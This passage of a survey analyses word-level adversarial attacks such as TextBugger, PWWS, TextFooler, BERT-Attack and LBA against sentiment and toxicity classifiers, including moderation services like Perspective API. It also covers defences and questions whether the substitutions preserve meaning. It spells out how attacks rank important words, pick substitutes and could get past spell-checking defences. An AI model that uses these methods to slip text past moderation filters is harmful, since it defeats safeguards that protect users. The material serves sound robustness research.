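Against Amazon's service, TextBugger needed to change only two or three words per review and took less than five seconds on average. It also worked on short texts: in a second collection, where reviews averaged 32 words, it changed Microsoft's classification 96.8% of the time by altering 4.2% of the words, or one or two per review. DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that only misspells words, changed 10% of the words in every text and still did worse against each service, fooling Microsoft's on 56.3% of the IMDB reviews. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to DeepWordBug choosing a misspelling at random, whereas TextBugger tests several and keeps the best.

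Perspective resisted the attack better than most of the other services. Its 98.7% accuracy on unaltered comments is probably inflated, because the comments came from a public competition run by Jigsaw, and Perspective may have been trained on the same collection. An attack counted as successful when it lowered the toxicity score below about 0.5. In one published example, three edits lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.22.

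The figures are less precise than they appear, because the paper gives conflicting values for some of them. For the white-box attack on the shorter reviews, it reports the success rate against the CNN as 85.1% in one place and 82.1% in another, and against the LSTM as 80.2% and 88.2%.

### What readers and a spelling checker caught

To test whether people still understood the altered texts, Li and colleagues recruited 297 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers labelled 500 original and 500 altered texts as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic, with about three people judging each text. All the altered texts had fooled a classifier. The workers labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts correctly. Their labels differed from the correct ones mainly on a few ambiguous texts.

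The workers also marked any word that looked suspicious or wrong. They found 30.1% of TextBugger's edits, compared with 38.0% of the original writers' own mistakes. Inserted spaces were the easiest edits to find, followed by look-alike characters, although people rarely noticed a 1 in place of an l. Replaced words were the hardest, partly because a replacement such as "No" for "no" does not look like a mistake.

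The study shows that readers judged the altered texts to have kept their labels. It does not show that the meaning survived, which a later section discusses, because a reader can label a 216-word review correctly without understanding all of it. Most of the edits were misspellings, so the 94.9% figure gives little information about replaced words in particular. Li and colleagues give no separate result for texts in which the program only replaced words.

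In the white-box attacks, nearly 90% of the altered texts had a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9 with the originals, well above the required 0.8. But changing a few words makes little difference to the embedding of a long review. Li and colleagues found that longer texts tended to have more edits for two of the three services they examined, while the similarity did not fall. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore a weak check on any single replacement in a long text.

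They then ran the altered texts through a context-aware spelling checker from Microsoft. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 20.8% on Amazon's service, but only from 60.1% to 35.6% on Perspective. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the substituted words, a smaller share than for any other type of edit, because they were spelled correctly.

This is why replacement is the part of the attack that remains a problem. A developer can correct misspellings before the text reaches the detector, or use a model that splits unknown words into smaller pieces. Neither helps with "dire", which is already in the detector's vocabulary, so the developer has to change what the detector has learned about the word.

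TextBugger's results don't show how much damage word replacements can do alone. Its search selected edits for their effect on an unprotected detector, so the success that remained after spelling correction was a by-product. An attacker who expected a spelling checker could run it inside the search and keep only edits that survived. Li and colleagues similarly suggest making a larger share of the edits word replacements, or letter swaps against Perspective, where the checker corrected fewer than 40% of the swaps. BERT-Attack and several earlier attacks only replace words.

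### Reusing altered texts and retraining on them

Li and colleagues tested how often the texts that had fooled their three classifiers also fooled other systems. On IMDB, each outside system misclassified between 14.5% and 31.4% of these texts. The rates were higher for toxic comments. Perspective misclassified 38.1% of the texts made to fool the linear model, and ParallelDots, a smaller service, misclassified 54.3%.

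Some of this apparent transfer may be ordinary error. ParallelDots misclassified 27.6% of the comments before anyone altered them, and Amazon's service misclassified 24.7% of the original film reviews. The rates for texts passed on to Amazon's service were 19.0%, 20.0% and 25.1%, close to its original error rate. Li and colleagues do not state whether they excluded texts that the second system had already misclassified. If they did not, the Amazon result is not evidence of transfer. The result for Perspective is much more convincing, because it misclassified only 1.3% of the unaltered comments.

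The same paper includes an early test of adversarial training, in which developers add altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Li and colleagues added 2,000 altered texts to each collection and retrained the three classifiers. The share of altered IMDB reviews that fooled the CNN dropped from 90.5% to 15.7%, and the share that fooled the LSTM dropped from 86.7% to 11.6%. For altered toxic comments, the share that fooled the LSTM fell from 94.8% to 11.0%. Retraining lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews by about four percentage points but slightly raised the linear model's.

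These reductions are probably too optimistic, because the retrained models were tested on texts that TextBugger had prepared, apparently against the original models. Such texts often fail against a different model. For example, the IMDB reviews that had fooled the CNN fooled the LSTM only 21.2% of the time, even without adversarial training. A stricter test would rerun the whole search against each retrained model, as many later studies of defences do. Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training is also limited because the developer must know the attack and have plenty of examples of it.

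### What became of the services

Li and colleagues reported the problem to the companies, which replied that they would fix it in their next versions. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later toxicity model from Jigsaw that has no fixed vocabulary. It reads a text as a series of bytes, the units in which computers store characters. At each position it scores blocks of one to four bytes, then averages the blocks using the scores as weights. This lets it learn during training which groups of characters belong together. No string can be "unknown" to the model, and a misspelled word still shares most of its bytes with the correct one.

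To test it, Lees and colleagues replaced letters in English comments with look-alikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", at rates of up to 50%. They measured how often each model scored a randomly chosen toxic comment above a harmless one. All the models did about equally well on unaltered comments and got worse as the rate rose, but the byte-based model beat the others, including the existing Perspective API, at every rate above zero. After extra training on comments in which 30% of the letters had been candidates for replacement, the byte-based model reached 86.0%, recovering everything it had lost, while a model with a conventional vocabulary recovered only to 84.5%. The replacements were random, so a search such as TextBugger's, which concentrates on the important words, would be a harder test.

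Jigsaw launched the new model in December 2021 for ten languages new to Perspective. English, which Li and colleagues used in their tests, stayed on the older system at the time, although Lees and colleagues planned to move the other languages to the new model later.

Another study from Jigsaw shows that testing a model only on ordinary comments can miss a weakness against misspellings. Large models are expensive to run, so developers often use distillation, training a small model to copy a large one's scores. Chvasta, Lees and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Distillation*, did this with a BERT-based toxicity model. The small model did slightly better than the large one on ordinary comments. But on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that each probe a particular ability, it scored 0.664, compared with 0.831 for the large model, by the same measure that Lees and colleagues used. Comments with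 swapped characters were among the three kinds of case where the small model fell furthest behind.

It is impossible to say how Perspective's resistance to TextBugger changed after 2018. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions or publishing a list of changes, according to Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 paper on the service's closure. They cite a 2023 study that rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts were no longer rated toxic and only 232 were newly rated toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The 60.1% success rate therefore applies to a version that nobody outside the company can identify or query.

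After Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat the test on any version. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying it. Researchers can't use this archive to run an attack like TextBugger, which needs a score for every new misspelling and replacement it tries. Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure and offers no direct help with moving to another. The same problem could arise with OpenAI's free moderation service, where the model can also change while its name stays the same.

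In a more recent audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested moderation services from some of the same companies. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their results also suggest that the services depend on particular words, though they did not rerun TextBugger or test the sentiment services. The moderation services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. Perspective missed 20.9% of the harmful comments in a mostly explicit collection, but 75.4% of those in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs. The two collections differ in more than their vocabulary, so the gap is only indirect evidence of what would happen if someone reworded a single comment.

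Researchers still use TextBugger to test new defences. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) used it alongside TextFooler and PWWS, two attacks from 2019 and 2020 that only replace words. The researchers chose these attacks partly for convenience, because they ran them with the software library TextAttack, which had few methods newer than 2021.

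## BERT-Attack and earlier synonym-substitution attacks

Four attacks from 2018 to 2020 change a text only by replacing whole words. Like TextBugger, they try out replacements, check how each one changes the detector's score, and keep the most damaging ones. They differ mainly in where they get their candidate words. The earliest uses neighbours in an embedding space, PWWS uses a dictionary of synonyms, TextFooler filters embedding neighbours more strictly, and BERT-Attack uses BERT's predictions of which words could fit in each position.

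### Embedding neighbours and a genetic search

In ordinary GloVe embeddings, which TextBugger uses, a word's neighbours can include its opposite. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, from earlier in 2018, reduces this risk with counter-fitting, which adjusts already trained embeddings to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms apart. A neighbour may still fit badly into the sentence, so the attack also filters the candidates with a language model.

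To make one change, the program picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours, and looks up its eight nearest neighbours. The language model scores how well each one fits the surrounding words, and the program keeps the best four. It then tries each of the four in the text, submits each version to the detector, and adopts the one that most raises the score for the wrong label.

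A greedy search would repeat this step and could never undo an early choice that turned out badly. The genetic search instead keeps 60 altered versions of the text. In each round, it retains the best version and builds 59 new ones. To build each new version, it picks two versions, favouring those with high scores, takes each word at random from one or the other, and makes one further change. This can combine useful replacements from two versions in the same text. The search stops when a version fools the detector or after 20 rounds.

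On film reviews cut to 100 words, this attack changed an LSTM's classification 97% of the time and altered 14.7% of the words. The greedy search, using the same candidates, succeeded 52% of the time and altered 19%. In one review, the program replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". These changes moved the LSTM's classification from negative, with 78% confidence, to positive, with 60% confidence.

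The attack was less successful on textual entailment, where it fooled a model on 70% of the pairs. The hypotheses averaged nine words, and the attack could change at most a quarter of the words in each, usually two. Its greater drawback is that it needs many queries, about 240 for a single round with 60 versions and four trials for each.

### WordNet synonyms and PWWS

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) wanted to fool a classifier by changing fewer words. Their attack, PWWS, takes candidate replacements from WordNet, where people listed the synonyms instead of computing them from distances between embeddings.

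PWWS also replaces names of people, places and organisations, which have no synonyms. It swaps in the name of the same type that appears most often in training texts with a different label from the original. Ren and colleagues consider this a slight change of meaning. That may be true in a film review, but changing the city in a news report changes what is being claimed.

The program first finds the most damaging candidate for each word. It then decides which words to replace first by giving each one a priority:

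H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i,  where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

S_i is the word's saliency, or how much the probability of the correct label falls when the "unknown" token replaces the word. ΔP_i is how much that probability falls when the best candidate replaces the word. Multiplying the two gives a low priority to an important word that has no damaging synonym.

In the invented linear detector, S is 0.48 for "terrible" and 0.14 for "weak". The softmax therefore gives "terrible" only about 1.4 times (e^0.34) the weight of "weak", so the order of replacement depends mostly on ΔP, which measures how much the available synonyms can change the detector's probability.

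Ren and colleagues compared several rules for choosing replacements, all with WordNet candidates, on a CNN that had classified 86.6% of IMDB reviews correctly:

| Rule | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random synonyms | 45.4% | 22.0% |
| Most damaging synonym, in the order of the text | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| Most damaging synonym, most salient words first | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| PWWS | 5.5% | 3.8% |

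In PWWS, choosing the most damaging synonym for each word causes most of the fall in accuracy. Replacing the most salient words first made little difference compared with working through the text from start to finish. Ranking words by both their salience and the effect of their synonyms cut the number of changed words by about three quarters. But to rank words this way, PWWS must test every candidate synonym for every word before it replaces any.

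The attack worked less well against classifiers that sort texts by topic. On news items, it lowered another CNN's accuracy from 90.6% to 56.7% and changed 16.8% of the words.

### TextFooler's filters

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that again used counter-fitted embeddings but added stricter checks on grammar and meaning. It was also one of the first attacks to target classifiers built on BERT.

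Like TextBugger, TextFooler measures each word's importance by deleting it. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the fall in the old label's, which ranks the word higher. It never replaces stop words, which are common function words such as "the" and "when".

Starting with the most important word, the program collects up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7 and discards any that are a different part of speech. It tries each remaining candidate in the text and uses a sentence encoder to reject versions that fall below a set similarity to the original. If any surviving candidates change the verdict, the program chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, like TextBugger, it keeps the substitution that most lowers the detector's confidence in its original verdict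 and moves to the next word.

Jin and colleagues say the encoder compares each version with the original text, but their written algorithm compares it with the text already altered by earlier replacements. If the program follows the algorithm, several small shifts in meaning could add up even though each one passes the check.

Without the encoder, the program chose worse replacements, such as "mise" for "place" in "like a south of the border melrose place" and "diction" for "expressive" in a comment about animated faces. But the attack also became stronger, lowering BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 6.2% instead of 11.5%. A loosely filtered attack therefore owes some of its success to replacements that a stricter filter would reject.

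TextFooler succeeded 99.7% of the time against an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews and changed 5.1% of the words. The genetic attack had a published success rate of 97.0% and changed 14.7% of the words. BERT was somewhat more robust than the LSTM, but its accuracy on the same reviews still fell from 90.9% to 13.6%.

Jin and colleagues also attacked classifiers that label news articles as real or fake. They found it easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier, but much harder to make a fake one look real. A single success rate for both kinds of article therefore overstates how often someone could get fake news past a detector.

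Counter-fitted embeddings are also limited because they give a word the same neighbours in every sentence. In one of TextFooler's failures, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" can mean "prove", but it doesn't in this sentence. Filtering can remove such a candidate but cannot produce a better one.

### How BERT-Attack works

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes the sentence into account from the start by using BERT to propose replacement words. BERT was pretrained as a masked language model, so it can propose words that suit a particular sentence. The attack uses one copy of BERT, unchanged since pretraining, against another copy that developers have trained further as a classifier. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its internals.

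The program begins by ranking the words. If S is the text and y its correct label, the importance of a word w is

I_w = o_y(S) − o_y(S with w masked)

Here o_y is the logit for the correct label, the raw score that a classifier computes before it converts its scores into probabilities. The program masks a word by replacing it with BERT's mask token. In the invented linear detector, the logit for "negative" is the sum s. If the mask token has a weight of 0, masking "terrible" lowers s from 2.3 to −0.3, so the importance of "terrible" is 2.6, the same as its weight. The program sorts the words by importance and works only on a set percentage at the top of the list.

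BERT-Attack then runs the whole sentence through the pretrained copy of BERT once. For every position, BERT gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the attack keeps the K most probable as candidates, where K is chosen by the attacker. A larger K gives the search more options and raises its success rate, but takes more queries.

BERT-Attack leaves the word to be replaced visible during this pass. Li and colleagues explain why with the sentence "I like the cat." If the program masked "cat", BERT would have only "I like the", and "dog" would fit as well as "cat". When "cat" is visible, BERT's predictions for that position tend to stay closer to its meaning. Masking could be worse in a film review, since "the plot was" can precede "brilliant" as easily as "terrible". Leaving the words visible also takes less computation, because masking would require a separate pass for each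 one.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, describe this step differently. They classify BERT-Attack as "mask-infilling", in which BERT predicts a hidden word, and attribute prediction from the unmasked sentence to BAE, another attack from 2020. But the BERT-Attack paper states that it does not mask the word when generating candidates. The confusion may come from the ranking step, where the program does mask each word. Chiang and Lee tested both methods, and the results that apply to BERT-Attack are those for the unmasked version, which they call "reconstruction".

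The program then removes stop words from the candidates and, if the classifier judges opinions, uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, which BERT does not distinguish from synonyms. Unlike TextFooler, it does not check the part of speech or use a sentence encoder while it searches. Li and colleagues rely instead on BERT to suggest words that fit the context, although they discard results whose similarity to the original falls below a threshold.

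BERT's tokenizer splits some words, such as "babbling", into pieces, and BERT predicts K candidate tokens for each piece. If K is 20, a word split into two pieces has 400 possible combinations, most of which are not words. The program uses BERT to compute each combination's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it is according to the model, and keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity. When Li and colleagues skipped split words, the attack reduced the accuracy of a Yelp review classifier to 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

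The program then replaces words greedily, as TextBugger does, starting with the most important word and using o_y to compare candidates. It stops at the first candidate that produces a wrong verdict, whereas TextFooler compares all the successful candidates and chooses the closest in meaning.

BERT-Attack runs BERT only once, on the original sentence, to generate all its candidate substitutes. After two or three replacements, the context has changed, but the remaining candidates were chosen to fit the original. Running BERT only once also makes the attack faster. Li and colleagues report an average of 16 seconds for an IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for the genetic attack.

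### Results against BERT in 2020

Li and colleagues attacked BERT-based classifiers for fake news, Yelp and IMDB reviews, and AG's News, a collection of short news items that the classifier sorts into four topics. They used 1,000 texts from each collection.

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news (885 words on average; 97.8% accuracy before) | BERT-Attack | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 |
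| | TextFooler | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| | Genetic | 58.3% | 1.1% | 28,508 |
| Yelp reviews (157 words; 95.6%) | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| IMDB reviews (215 words; 90.9%) | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| AG's News (43 words; 94.2%) | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |
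| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | Genetic | 51.0% | 16.9% | 3,495 |

BERT-Attack lowered classifiers' accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler did, but it was clearly more efficient. On the fake-news articles, it changed about 10 words out of 885, while TextFooler changed about 100, and it needed roughly a third as many queries. More than half of its 1,558 queries probably went into ranking the words, which takes one query per word.

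Li and colleagues ran the genetic attack on only 50 texts from each of the fake news and IMDB datasets, so those results are rough. With 50 texts, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

TextFooler outperformed BERT-Attack when the attacks could change only the hypotheses in SNLI, which average eight words. TextFooler lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%, while BERT-Attack lowered it to 7.4%. When the attacks changed the longer premises, BERT-Attack did better, lowering accuracy to 16.1%, compared with 20.8% for TextFooler. Li and colleagues suggest that a very short sentence gives BERT too little context to generate sensible replacements, and that synonym lists could help in such cases.

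The attack also worked on classifiers not built on the version of BERT that supplied the candidates. On IMDB reviews, it reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 89.8% to 10.2%. Using a larger BERT model gave little protection, as accuracy still fell from 98.2% to 12.4%. Both attacks changed fewer than 3% of the words.

All these figures are for classifiers of the BERT generation. They show that pretraining on large amounts of text did not by itself make a detector robust, but we can't infer from them how a current detector would perform.

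### How much the order of replacement matters

Ranking the words takes many queries, so Li and colleagues tested whether it was worth the cost. On MultiNLI, where BERT's accuracy was 85.1%, they changed the order in which the program worked through the words:

| Order | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

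Even when the attack replaced words in the worst possible order, BERT's accuracy was only 27.2%. The attack still chooses the most damaging candidate for each word, and in a short sentence it soon reaches an important one.

A similar test of TextFooler gave a much larger difference. Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random but changed the same share of words as in the normal attack. BERT's accuracy was then 68.3% instead of 11.5% on short film reviews, and 80.8% instead of 12.5% on AG's News.

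The tasks and attacks differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably the limit on changed words. BERT-Attack could make up for a bad order by changing more words, and TextFooler could not. The PWWS comparison supports this explanation, since replacing words in the order of the text was nearly as effective as other rules but took many more changes. An attacker therefore needs to know which words the detector relies on, unless a heavily altered text is acceptable.

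### Transfer and retraining

Both papers tested whether texts altered to fool one model would also fool another. In the BERT-Attack tests, the second model still correctly classified between 71% and 87% of the altered IMDB reviews, but only between 43% and 60% of the altered texts from MultiNLI, an entailment dataset. Jin and colleagues also found that altered texts fooled other models more often in entailment than in reviews.

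Some of these errors would have happened anyway, particularly on MultiNLI, where even unaltered pairs are difficult. On the IMDB reviews, however, the larger BERT model misclassified 13% to 14% of the texts altered to fool other models, compared with 1.8% of ordinary reviews. So an attacker who cannot query a detector could expect some success, but far less than with direct access.

The first attempts at adversarial training gave mixed results. In one, a new model was trained on data that included 1,000 reviews altered by the genetic attack. It classified almost all of those 1,000 correctly but was no more robust on the test reviews, so it had apparently memorised the examples.

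Li and colleagues had more success when they trained their MultiNLI classifier further on texts that BERT-Attack had altered. Its accuracy under a new attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack also had to change 10.5% of the words instead of 8.8%, but it still succeeded on about 73% of the pairs that the retrained classifier had got right. With TextFooler, retraining raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

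### Attacks with less access

Every attack described so far needs the detector's scores, at least while the attacker is preparing the text. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that most commercial services return only a label. Each query may also cost money, and sending many nearly identical texts could expose the attacker. The LBA attack uses only the label and a fixed number of queries.

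LBA starts by replacing words with random synonyms until the verdict changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. At this point it has an adversarial example, but usually a clumsy one. To improve it, the program picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym. It rates each proposed text x′ by

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x)

where Q measures quality, combining similarity to the original x, the number of changed words, grammar and perplexity. A estimates how likely the text is to fool the detector. Without scores, the program cannot measure a word's importance directly, so it counts how often each position has been among the changes in versions that succeeded. A is a softmax over these counts. A position with two more successes than another therefore gets e², or about 7.4, times the weight.

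The program compares the proposal's rating with the current text's rating, adjusts for similarity, and usually discards a poor proposal without querying the detector. It occasionally accepts a worse version so that it does not get stuck on the first reasonable solution. Getting stuck this way is a weakness of greedy search that the genetic attack also tried to avoid, but LBA deals with it using far less information.

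Guo and colleagues tested LBA on six models, including BERT and the much larger LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o, though neither of the larger two is a current model. They report that LBA did better than earlier label-only attacks on all their measures, so hiding the scores is not a complete defence.

Attackers can also prepare altered texts without feedback from the target model. *SEP-Attack* (2026) searches for replacements using a group of substitute models, then selects several altered versions to try on the target. It counts the attack as successful if any version changes the verdict, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those of an attacker who has only one attempt, such as someone posting a single comment.

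### Newer tests on older models and on Bangla

Some recent studies still attack the older generation of classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) returns to genetic search with an attack called GAversary. It chooses words at random and uses the four words on either side to find replacements in counter-fitted embeddings. GAversary lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier on short film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE lowered it to 36.5%. But GAversary changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE.

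Singh and colleagues did not run TextFooler or BERT-Attack, though older results suggest that both would have been stronger baselines. On AG's News, GAversary left a BERT classifier with 73.2% accuracy after about 218 queries per text, whereas BERT-Attack had left one with 10.6% after 213. The classifiers were not identical, and GAversary changed somewhat fewer words on these texts, but these differences probably don't explain such a wide gap.

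GAversary also has no check on grammar or similarity. It sometimes replaced "the" with "per", although its rules exclude stop words. Like competing attacks, it replaced names with other names.

Most of this research is on English. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked five models that classify opinions in Bangla, which has over 230 million speakers but few of the dictionaries and other resources that English attacks rely on. On average, BAE changed 54.2% of the correct classifications and TextFooler changed 32.1%.

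These rates are for models that had already gone through adversarial training, so a substantial weakness remained after it. Ahmed and colleagues do not give matching figures for the same models without that training, so we cannot tell how much it helped.

Pretraining specifically on Bangla did not make a model more robust. BAE succeeded least often against MuRIL, which covers many Indian languages (40.2%), and most often against BanglishBERT, one of the two models made for Bangla (64.2%). Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL's larger vocabulary of word pieces makes it depend less on single tokens, but they did not test this.

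They also designed their own word-swapping attack, which hides each important word and has a multilingual model fill the gap. In one published example, it replaced "we" with "one person" as the subject of a sentence, and the classifier's label changed from neutral to positive. BERT-Attack tries to avoid such changes of meaning by leaving the original word in view. Their attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the hardened models.

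Ahmed and colleagues used a sentence encoder with a similarity threshold of 0.7 to check whether the altered sentences kept their meaning, without human reviewers. They acknowledge that the encoder can overestimate similarity for very short Bangla texts, so some of the counted successes may be attacks that changed the opinion expressed.

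## Whether the substitutions preserve meaning

Results like BERT-Attack's invite a simple argument. The replacements preserved the meaning of the text, and the correct label depends on the meaning, so the correct label stayed the same. The detector's verdict changed, so the detector does not track meaning. If the replacements altered the meaning, however, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a detector that tracked meaning perfectly would sometimes have to change its verdict too. (Whether labels really depend on meaning alone is the subject of the next section.)

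### Published examples

The BERT-Attack examples below come from Li and colleagues, who designed it. The TextFooler examples come from later tests by Morris and colleagues.

| Attack | Original | Altered | Change of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | to make the story more "horrible?" | to make the plot more "horrible?" | Negative to positive |
| BERT-Attack | I highly recommend it | I inordinately recommend it | Positive to negative |
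| BERT-Attack | Some rooms have balconies | Many rooms have balconies | Contradiction to neutral |
| TextFooler | a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride | a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike | Positive to negative |
| TextFooler | always watchable yet hardly memorable | always watchable yet just memorable | Negative to positive |

Replacing "story" with "plot" changes almost nothing, and no reader would call the review positive, because it is a long complaint about a television adaptation. "Inordinately" means "excessively", so it is a poor synonym for "highly". But a reader would still take that review as praise, because the reviewer has just said that he could watch the film over and over again.

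In the balcony example, the model had to compare the sentence with the hypothesis "All of the rooms have balconies off of them." People usually take "some rooms" to mean "some but not all", which makes the pair a contradiction. "Many rooms" is a different claim and easier to reconcile with the hypothesis, so "neutral" is a defensible answer.

TextFooler's replacements in the table change the opinion being expressed. A film that is "just memorable" is arguably better than one that is "hardly memorable", and the classifier went from 84% confidence in "negative" to 99.8% confidence in "positive". This switch is some evidence that the classifier does respond to meaning, yet the attack's success rate includes it as a classifier failure.

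The "memorable" example is one of ten attempts that Morris and colleagues picked at random, so it is not an unusually bad case. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten. Its successes also included changing "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" and replacing "possession", the title of the film under review, with "property".

### What the attack papers asked their judges

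Most papers that introduce an attack include a small test with human readers. Li and colleagues gave three people 100 original and 100 altered texts, mixed together, from each of two collections and took the majority's label. The readers' accuracy fell from 91% on the originals to 85% on the altered texts for IMDB reviews, and from 90% to 70% for MultiNLI.

The MultiNLI result suggests that in about a fifth of the pairs, the altered text no longer clearly supported the original label. Li and colleagues point out that a hypothesis often repeats words from its premise, so changing one of those words makes the relation hard to judge. This explains the fall, but it also means the replacement damaged something the label depended on. Such cases can explain only part of the attack's success, since BERT's accuracy fell much further, to below 10%.

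The judges also gave the altered IMDB reviews an average "semantic" score of 3.9, compared with 4.1 for the originals. They were apparently rating how much sense each text made on its own, since an original review can't differ in meaning from itself. The scores therefore don't show whether the altered reviews kept the meaning of the originals.

Jin and colleagues found that readers gave the original and TextFooler's altered version the same label in 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs. They also asked judges whether each altered text was similar to the original, dissimilar, or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues object to this kind of question because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when one word reverses the meaning.

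It is still common to test whether an attack preserves meaning by asking people to label the altered text. Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label the sentiment of 50 altered reviews for each attack and collection, and they treat the volunteers' accuracy as confirmation that LBA preserves the original meaning. But accurate labels show only that the sentiment was preserved, since sentences with the same sentiment can differ in meaning, as "the plot was terrible" and "the acting was terrible" do.

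### Asking about meaning directly

Morris and colleagues asked more directly whether TextFooler and the genetic attack preserve meaning. For each combination of attack and collection, they took 100 texts that had fooled a classifier and showed each beside its original, with the differences highlighted. Ten Mechanical Turk workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

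TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"), the minimum the researchers had proposed. On a typical text, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer, so any line between preserved and altered meaning is partly arbitrary.

The altered texts also had more grammatical errors. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, found new errors in half of TextFooler's texts and about a third of the genetic attack's. Many were mistakes that people seldom make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick". Across 3,115 texts, cases of "a" before a plural rose from 20 in the originals to 294 in the altered versions.

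The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler that used the same search. The original attack, as they ran it, accepted a replacement if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's, though Jin and colleagues' own description gives 0.7. To find a better minimum, they asked people to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages, and chose the similarity at which the average answer reached "agree". This gave 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentence-encoder similarity. They also rejected any replacement that added an error LanguageTool could find.

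| Texts | Meaning rating, original / strict | Success, original / strict | Success of the strict version without its word-similarity minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0% / 13.9% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2% / 5.3% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6% / 10.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% / 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | 95.1% / 14.8% | 82.7% |

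The success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20% on every collection. Most of the fall came from requiring the replacement to be close to the original word, as the last column shows. Dropping only the minimum sentence-encoder score raised the success rate to between 23% and 45%, and dropping the grammar check hardly changed it.

A weak search does not explain the low success rates either. On short film reviews, switching to the genetic search under the same strict rules raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although queries per text rose from 27 to about 4,400. Few combinations of the replacements that these rules allow seem to fool BERT.

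### Judging one replacement at a time

A reader comparing two long texts may overlook a bad replacement. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues therefore had people judge individual replacements. They attacked BERT classifiers for AG's News and short Yelp reviews, then took 100 replacements from each of four attacks and showed each one in an 11-word fragment. Workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning, where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

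| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Replacements rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BERT-Attack and BAE, which both take their candidates from BERT, did worst. A word can fit a sentence but change its meaning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that BERT's candidates can be antonyms or unrelated words. PWWS did nearly as well as TextFooler when workers saw only the two words, with 21% rated above 5, but dropped to 13% when they saw the context. WordNet's synonyms often match a different sense of the word from the one in the text.

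In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers added a warning about this to the instructions and rejected workers who failed test pairs.

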